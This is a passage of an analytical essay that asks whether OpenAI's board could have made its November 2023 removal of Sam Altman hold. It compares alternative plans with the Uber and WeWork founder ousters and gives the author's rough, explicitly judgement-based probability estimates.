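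### Settling earlier or holding out

The directors got better final terms than Altman's side had first demanded by refusing to resign over the weekend. His side had wanted the existing board to go, and the staff demanded the same on Monday. By Tuesday Altman had accepted that D'Angelo would stay on the board, that there would be an inquiry, and that he would lose his own board seat. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* gave the directors credit for these terms at the time, though it argued that their silence had doomed them.

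The directors might have got similar terms on Saturday afternoon, before Altman had Microsoft's plan and before the staff had organised. He was ambivalent about returning and was asking for changes in governance, which the directors wanted too. A settlement then would have spared the company three days of turmoil. But nobody is known to have put such terms to him, and he was angry enough that he might well have refused, so the chance of a settlement was perhaps one in three.

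Holding out for several more days would have been very risky. Shear might have resigned, and some employees would have started accepting Microsoft's offers. But the directors could probably have taken one more day to improve the wording, because hundreds of people could not change employers overnight and Altman's side also wanted a deal before Thanksgiving.

They needed that day because, as far as is publicly known, much of what they later lost was never clearly promised. They could have asked for a minimum period, such as two years, before Altman could rejoin the board. They could also have insisted that OpenAI publish a written report with confidential names removed, and that someone other than Taylor supervise the inquiry. Altman would probably have fought the two-year wait, but he would have found it harder to refuse a published report, since he maintained that he had done nothing to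 deserve dismissal. After Toner and McCauley resigned, they could not enforce any of the terms, and D'Angelo had one vote out of three.

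## Could a better plan have made the removal hold?

The removal might have failed even if the directors had avoided their mistakes. If the staff and Microsoft could undo any dismissal of Altman, careful preparation might have delayed his return by only a week or two.

### Bad execution or a hopeless fight

Pozner, the management scholar who criticised the Friday announcement, told MacLellan that the directors may have made the right decision and then undermined it by carrying it out badly. Epstein and Yoler pointed to surprised investors and a small board, both of which a different plan could have addressed. Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, was less sure. He thought the nonprofit structure was sensible but wondered whether the pressure to make money from the technology was "just too great".

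Newton argued in Platformer that the board could not have won "even if it had communicated its position effectively", because Altman was popular and ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit "an afterthought" to the staff. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord similarly told Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

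*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the most developed version of this view. In its account, the employees and Microsoft were "superstakeholders" who could cripple the company by withdrawing, so the board "had little choice but to acquiesce". But the chapter presents this as speculation and says the directors may have misjudged how much power these groups had. A board that had judged this correctly might have planned differently.

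Toner and McCauley have said things that support both views. Their May 2024 article in The Economist, "AI firms mustn't govern themselves", puts them close to Newton on whether a company's own board can be relied on to restrain it. But Toner's testimony that Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind" suggests Toner believes Murati could have changed the outcome. The two opinions are compatible, because a safeguard that depends on the interim chief executive's bravery is a poor one even if it could have worked that weekend.

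Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, blame the crisis at OpenAI on the directors' independence from investors. They compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, on matters of social mission. In 2021 those directors decided, over Unilever's objections, to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the business selling its ice cream in Israel. Unilever then gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. At both companies, directors who answered to nobody harmed or endangered investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors appointed by people with money at risk.

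They may be right, but perhaps only because such directors would not have fired Altman at all while OpenAI's value was rising so fast. They thank Summers, one of the directors who replaced the old board, for his comments on their paper.

### The argument that no plan could have worked

The case for Newton's view rests on four premises:

1. OpenAI's employees could leave together.
2. Microsoft could hire them and keep using OpenAI's models.
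3. Altman was willing to lead them.
4. The directors had nothing comparable to offer the staff or to threaten them with.

If all four were true no matter what the directors did, the staff and Microsoft could always force them to choose between Altman and a company without employees. Directors who wanted a working company would have to take Altman back.

The argument that no plan could have made the removal hold shows that the staff and Microsoft were able to reverse the firing, but it also needs to show that they would have done so under any plan. Whether staff could leave depended mostly on contracts and the job market, which the directors could not change in November 2023, but whether they wanted to leave depended partly on how the directors treated people.

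**The staff.** OpenAI's employees could easily find other work, but to leave together they also needed a shared grievance and a reason to expect that colleagues would go too. The directors gave them the grievance by refusing to explain themselves and by demoting Brockman. The directors were only partly responsible for the danger to the share sale. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors were pulling out and considering revaluing OpenAI's equity at zero. Any buyer would have hesitated after the sudden loss of a chief executive, but a value of zero makes sense only if everyone else may leave too.

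Microsoft's licence, chips and money were in place long before the firing. Altman once told an interviewer that Microsoft could effectively paralyse OpenAI's work by cutting off access to its servers. Marcus, in *No one person should be trusted here*, quotes a commentator who said OpenAI's structure had been "basically a time bomb" since the 2019 deal with Microsoft. Kahn wrote on the Sunday of the crisis that if Altman returned, he would probably have Nadella to thank.

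What Microsoft would do with this power was less certain. On Friday it publicly reaffirmed its commitment to OpenAI and Murati, according to Fried and Reiter. The directors could have built on that statement, but by Saturday night Nadella had a new company ready for Altman. Although they could not remove Nadella's fear of losing the team, they could perhaps have given him less reason to act on it within two days.

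**Altman.** The directors had the most influence over this premise, though they seem to have given it little thought. Altman's first reaction was to offer help, and on Sunday he was still telling Murati that he might walk away. He testified in 2026 that he returned because he "cared about the mission and the people", according to California Insider. This account flatters him, and Musk's lawyer pressed him about his conditions for returning, which included getting rid of the old board. Still, it suggests that his decision to fight was not certain from the start. The directors publicly questioned his honesty, offered him no terms and left him afraid of lawsuits. Had they treated him differently, he could still have used his reputation and contacts to start a rival, but he might have done so later and taken fewer people with him.

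The directors had no fortune of their own, and OpenAI needed new capital, which Altman was good at raising. However, Fried and Reiter point out that they had full control of the for-profit business, including its funds and personnel, which the directors of Ben & Jerry's never had. They could have offered employees new equity or retention payments, offered Microsoft a board observer, and promised Altman not to sue him. Microsoft could have paid employees more, but those who only wanted to stay and be paid would not have needed a better offer than Microsoft's if they believed OpenAI would still exist in a month.

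So the premises support a weaker conclusion than Newton's: any plan was likely to fail because it had to overcome people who could reverse it. How likely failure was depends on the alternatives the directors had.

### The alternatives they discussed

The directors considered milder steps. According to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a summary of Hao's book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, Toner suggested setting Altman more specific goals and reviewing his performance after 12 months. Sutskever replied that Altman would meet the goals but the management problems would remain. The directors also discussed removing Brockman from the board.

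The directors chose to dismiss Altman partly because they thought OpenAI could run without him under Murati, and they expected the company's reputation to attract an excellent successor. Their optimism is easier to understand given that Murati reportedly told them on Thursday evening that she was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft. But she had just heard the news and had not yet faced angry colleagues, so her confidence was weak evidence that the plan would work.

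### The same day with better preparation

The directors could still have fired Altman on 17 November but prepared more in secret. They could have chosen an outsider as interim chief executive, written an account of incidents they had witnessed, and arranged for D'Angelo to call Nadella once the papers were signed.

This plan addresses the most damaging failures of the first 24 hours. According to 中国企业家杂志, at a staff meeting about two hours after the announcement, Murati read out an employee's question about whether a specific event had led to the decision. Sutskever said he could not give details. With an agreed account, he or an independent director could have described how Altman misinformed the board about the GPT-4 approvals.

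The extra risk is small: a candidate whom the directors approached after the vote might have phoned Altman that night.

Preparation would not have made Altman less popular or reassured the buyers of employees' shares, and it might not have kept Microsoft neutral. The directors might also have lost the argument over whether their reasons were good enough. This plan was risky, but it had the smallest drawbacks and required nobody's cooperation before the vote. Its chance of success was perhaps 25 percent, compared with about 10 percent for what the directors actually did.

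### An outside inquiry with Altman on leave

The directors could have announced that Altman would be on leave while a law firm examined complaints about him. Employees would have had less reason to revolt over a temporary leave, and Altman would have had a chance to answer the complaints.

Uber had taken a similar route. Its founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, went on leave in June 2017 after the former US attorney general Eric Holder reported on the company's culture, according to The Drive's *Uber Employees Start Petition to Reinstate Travis Kalanick*. A committee of more than ten executives took over daily operations. About a week later, investors forced him to resign.

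Uber's example is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Kalanick went on leave voluntarily, after his mother's death and months of scandal, and the inquiry had already finished. Altman would have gone unwillingly, at the start of an inquiry that might take three months, and he could have spent that time talking to Sutskever, Nadella and the staff. Buyers would have been reluctant to complete the share sale before they knew who would run OpenAI, so employees waiting for money from it would have wanted the inquiry to end quickly, preferably with Altman back.

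To suspend Altman without a formal meeting that he and Brockman could attend, the directors would first have had to remove both men from the board. Employees would then have seen the suspension as a firing.

An inquiry might also have cleared Altman. WilmerHale found that his conduct did not require his removal, although it reported to a board that he had helped to choose. If Altman had a 60 percent chance of forcing an early return, and the inquiry otherwise had a 50 percent chance of supporting dismissal, the removal would have had about a 20 percent chance of holding.

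That is slightly worse than firing him on 17 November with good preparation, but failure would have done less damage. If lawyers had cleared Altman, the independent directors could probably have kept their seats and imposed some conditions on his return. Directors who cared more about supervising Altman than about replacing him might reasonably have preferred this plan.

### New directors first

If three experienced people had filled the empty seats, the board would no longer have depended on Sutskever. One of them might also have replaced a chief executive before and had the respect of employees and investors.

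Electing a director took four of the six votes, the same number as firing Altman. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could together block any candidate, and the search for new directors had already stalled. The independent directors therefore needed Sutskever's vote to appoint the people who would make his vote unnecessary, and if they had his vote, they could already fire Altman.

Removing Brockman from the board first would have made the plan less dependent on Sutskever. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley would have needed his vote only once, to remove Brockman. They would then have been a majority of the five remaining directors, and could have elected new directors, ordered an inquiry or dismissed Altman even if Sutskever changed his mind the next day.

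This plan made sense for the vote count but was otherwise dangerous. Altman would have understood immediately what the independent directors were doing, while he still ran the company. He could have threatened to resign, and employees would have rallied to him and Brockman before the board had accused him of anything. New directors would also have wanted to hear Altman's side, and some might have sided with him.

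It was possible to find good candidates quickly, since Summers agreed to join within about a day of D'Angelo suggesting him. But he was joining as part of a settlement that everyone wanted, and few people of his standing would have volunteered for a fight with Altman. The independent directors had perhaps one chance in three of filling the seats with people who would judge the case on its merits. If they had managed it, the removal might have had a 40 percent chance of holding, which puts the chance of both at about 13 percent.

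### Waiting for the share sale

Employees sold their shares to Thrive in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. That was nearly three times the previous year's valuation of $29 billion. The crisis may have delayed the sale, so in November 2023 the directors could have expected it to happen sooner.

Firing Altman after the share sale would have removed the most urgent financial grievance, and investors could no longer have threatened to withdraw from the sale. The effect on loyalty is less clear. Employees usually sell only part of their equity in such sales, so they would still have cared about the rest. People with a few million dollars can also afford to resign on principle. Some employees quit on the first day despite giving up a chance to sell.

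Waiting would also have meant letting investors pay full price for shares while the directors secretly planned to remove the person those investors most valued. US securities fraud law covers private shares, so the buyers might have sued. The secrecy would have embarrassed the directors, whose main complaint about Altman was that he withheld information.

Above all, their majority might not have lasted. Altman had already tried to get Toner off the board, and Sutskever had supported that only weeks earlier. The four directors had perhaps an even chance of staying together until the sale closed. If they did, and used the time to prepare, the removal might have had a 30 percent chance of holding, or 15 percent overall.

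| Plan | Main failure it removes | Main new risk | Rough chance that the removal holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the directors did | None | None | 10% |
| Same day, better prepared | No reasons, no committed successor, no explanation to Microsoft | A candidate warns Altman the night before | 25% |
| Outside inquiry with Altman on leave | No hearing and no independent evidence | Altman has months to organise his return | 20% |
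| New directors first | Dependence on Sutskever's vote | Open conflict while Altman is still in charge | 13% |
| Waiting for the share sale | Staff fear losing an imminent payout | Altman wins back Sutskever or removes Toner | 15% |

These percentages are judgements, and the differences between the last three rows are too small to mean much. The table does support acting in November over waiting, because every option that involved waiting depended on Sutskever continuing to support the removal.

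### Kalanick at Uber, Neumann at WeWork

Founders sometimes lose control of their companies permanently. Kalanick resigned from Uber on 20 June 2017 and never ran it again. Adam Neumann, who co-founded the office-rental company WeWork, resigned as its chief executive on 24 September 2019. In both cases, the people who wanted the founder out had a weaker legal position than OpenAI's directors did.

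Five investors, including the venture capital firm Benchmark, demanded Kalanick's resignation. According to Isaac, in *Uber founder Travis Kalanick resigns as CEO*, they owned more than a quarter of Uber's stock and had about 40 percent of the votes, while Kalanick controlled a majority. About half an hour before the news broke, Axios' *Group of Uber investors wants a new CEO* reported that they could not really fire him as long as two longtime allies on the board stayed loyal to him. It was also unclear who would replace him. The investors delivered a letter to Kalanick in Chicago, and he agreed to resign after long discussions.

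Neumann had even more formal protection. A corporate governance specialist told Fortune (2019) that WeWork's board could vote to fire him, but he could replace the board. *WeWork's Neumann voted to oust himself as CEO after failed IPO* (Franklin, Sen and Koh, 2019) reports that he nevertheless voted for his own removal, and that Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank was WeWork's biggest backer, led the effort to remove him. The National's *WeWork CEO steps down and cedes control after investor revolt* adds that other shareholders had also turned against Neumann because WeWork's estimated value had plunged.

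| | Uber, 2017 | WeWork, 2019 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the founder out | Five large investors | SoftBank and other shareholders | Four directors |
| Who held the votes | Kalanick | Neumann | The four directors |
| Where the main backers stood | Several led the removal | SoftBank led the removal | Microsoft and Thrive wanted Altman back |
| Condition of the company | Months of scandal, lawsuits and a federal inquiry | Failed stock market listing, cash running out | Rapid growth, share sale pending |
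| What the founder kept at first | Board seat and shares | Post of non-executive chairman and shares | No post at OpenAI |

SoftBank's power came from its money. By October WeWork was weeks away from running out of cash, according to Dawn's *How SoftBank made WeWork an offer it had to accept* (2019), and Neumann was pleading with the company's largest lender for $5 billion. Uber was in less danger, but its investors could still make future fundraising very difficult. OpenAI's directors had the votes to remove Altman, but the people with the money were on his side.

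The founders also got something for leaving. Kalanick stayed on Uber's board and announced in his own words that he was stepping aside for the company's sake, and the board praised him for having "always put Uber first". The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Neumann would sell about $1 billion of stock to SoftBank and receive a consulting fee of roughly $185 million. SoftBank's Marcelo Claure told angry employees that this was the "price" of ending Neumann's voting rights, according to Reuters (2019).

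OpenAI's directors could not have copied that deal. Altman counted as an independent director and was not allowed a financial interest in the company, as Fried and Reiter note, so he had no large holding for anyone to buy. That rule, which had once seemed a safeguard against greed, left him with little to lose by fighting in November 2023 and gave the directors almost no way to pay him to leave. They could still have offered a respectful announcement and a promise not to sue.

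WeWork's board also had successors ready. It named Artie Minson and Sebastian Gunningham joint chief executives the same day, according to The Register (2019). Both already held senior positions at the company, and its main funder supported them. Uber had no successor ready, which shows that having one helps but is not essential when the investors agree.

### How many Uber employees wanted Kalanick back

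At least 91 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the employee letter, a far larger share than at Uber, where more than 1,100 employees signed one asking for Kalanick's return "in an operational role". Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return* puts the Uber signers at nearly 10 percent of the staff, not counting drivers. Techamper's *Some Uber employees are circulating a petition to get Travis Kalanick reinstated* (2017), a copy of a report in The Verge, gives a workforce of 15,000, which would make the share about 7 percent.

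The Uber figure probably understates support, because the organisers had collected the names in less than 12 hours, before most employees had seen the letter. But the signatories only said they disagreed with his departure. They did not threaten to quit, and no company had offered to hire them all and let them continue the same work, so Uber's board could ignore them without risking the business.

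WeWork's employees had even less reason to fight for their founder. They faced mass job cuts while Neumann stood to receive as much as $1.2 billion. *‘You’ve Got to Be Kidding Me’* (Huet and Tan, 2019) takes its title from one employee's response. WeWork's employees no longer shared in Neumann's success, whereas employees at OpenAI expected to become rich because of Altman.

### What two cases can show

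Uber and WeWork are a biased sample because they were chosen as cases where the removal lasted. A fair test would cover all attempts to remove a founder, including those that failed and those that directors abandoned before anyone heard of them. Both companies were also in trouble, and their founders had already lost much of their support, so it is hard to tell how much good tactics helped.

Both companies also had trouble after their chief executives left. In August 2017, Benchmark sued Kalanick and complained that he was still involved in Uber's business and had undermined the search for his successor. Other shareholders then asked Benchmark to give up its board seat, according to Fortune (2017). Uber's board still appointed an outsider, Dara Khosrowshahi, that month. WeWork went bankrupt in November 2023, four years after Neumann left, so it met the test of a working company only for a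 time.

Even so, the two cases show that founders with devoted followers and strong legal protection can lose their jobs and stay out, which rules out one simple explanation of what happened at OpenAI. The cases also fit the claim in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* that economic power matters more than votes. Investors succeeded at Uber without a majority, while OpenAI's directors had one and failed. But investors led both removals, so neither case shows that a board can remove a successful founder against the wishes of both the staff and the main investor, as the four directors tried to do.

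### When the removal could have held

The most promising possibility was to offer Altman a settlement like the one he hinted at on Sunday, but before the announcement. After signing the papers on Thursday, the directors could have let him choose between leaving on agreed terms, with a respectful joint announcement and no lawsuits, and facing a public account of why they had dismissed him. That would have given them both an offer and a threat, which they lacked all weekend. If Altman had accepted, employees would have had nobody to follow to Microsoft, and Nadella would have had much less to gain by hiring them.

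Altman would probably have refused such terms. He wanted the job and had good reason to think his friends could get it back for him. He might also have used the negotiating time to call them. There was perhaps a 15 percent chance that he would have accepted the terms and kept to them for the first few weeks. If he had, the removal would have had about an 80 percent chance of holding.

Without a settlement, three conditions had to coincide:

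- **An interim chief executive who accepted the decision, and enough senior people willing to work under them.** With good preparation, the chance was perhaps 50 percent.
- **No public offer from Microsoft to hire the team in the first week.** After a proper call from D'Angelo, the overall chance was about 25 percent. It would have been higher, perhaps 40 percent, if OpenAI's senior people were staying.
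- **Employees who believed that their shares would keep most of their value.** If the first two conditions held, a buyer would probably have come back, perhaps at a lower price. The chance was then about 65 percent.

Multiplying 50, 40 and 65 percent gives 13 percent, which is too pessimistic because meeting one condition would have made the others more likely. Buyers would have had more confidence in a company whose researchers were staying, and Nadella would have been slower to make an offer nobody had asked for. The same connections worked against the directors in November 2023. Once Murati wavered, the executives had no reason to accept the decision, and each day of uncertainty made Microsoft's help more attractive.

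A better plan would have had an estimated 23 percent chance of making the removal hold, with 12 points from a settlement and 11 from holding out without one. The inputs are rough, so any estimate from 10 to 40 percent would be defensible. Much of the remaining doubt comes from Microsoft, because the directors could influence Nadella's timing but could not give him a reason to prefer OpenAI without Altman.
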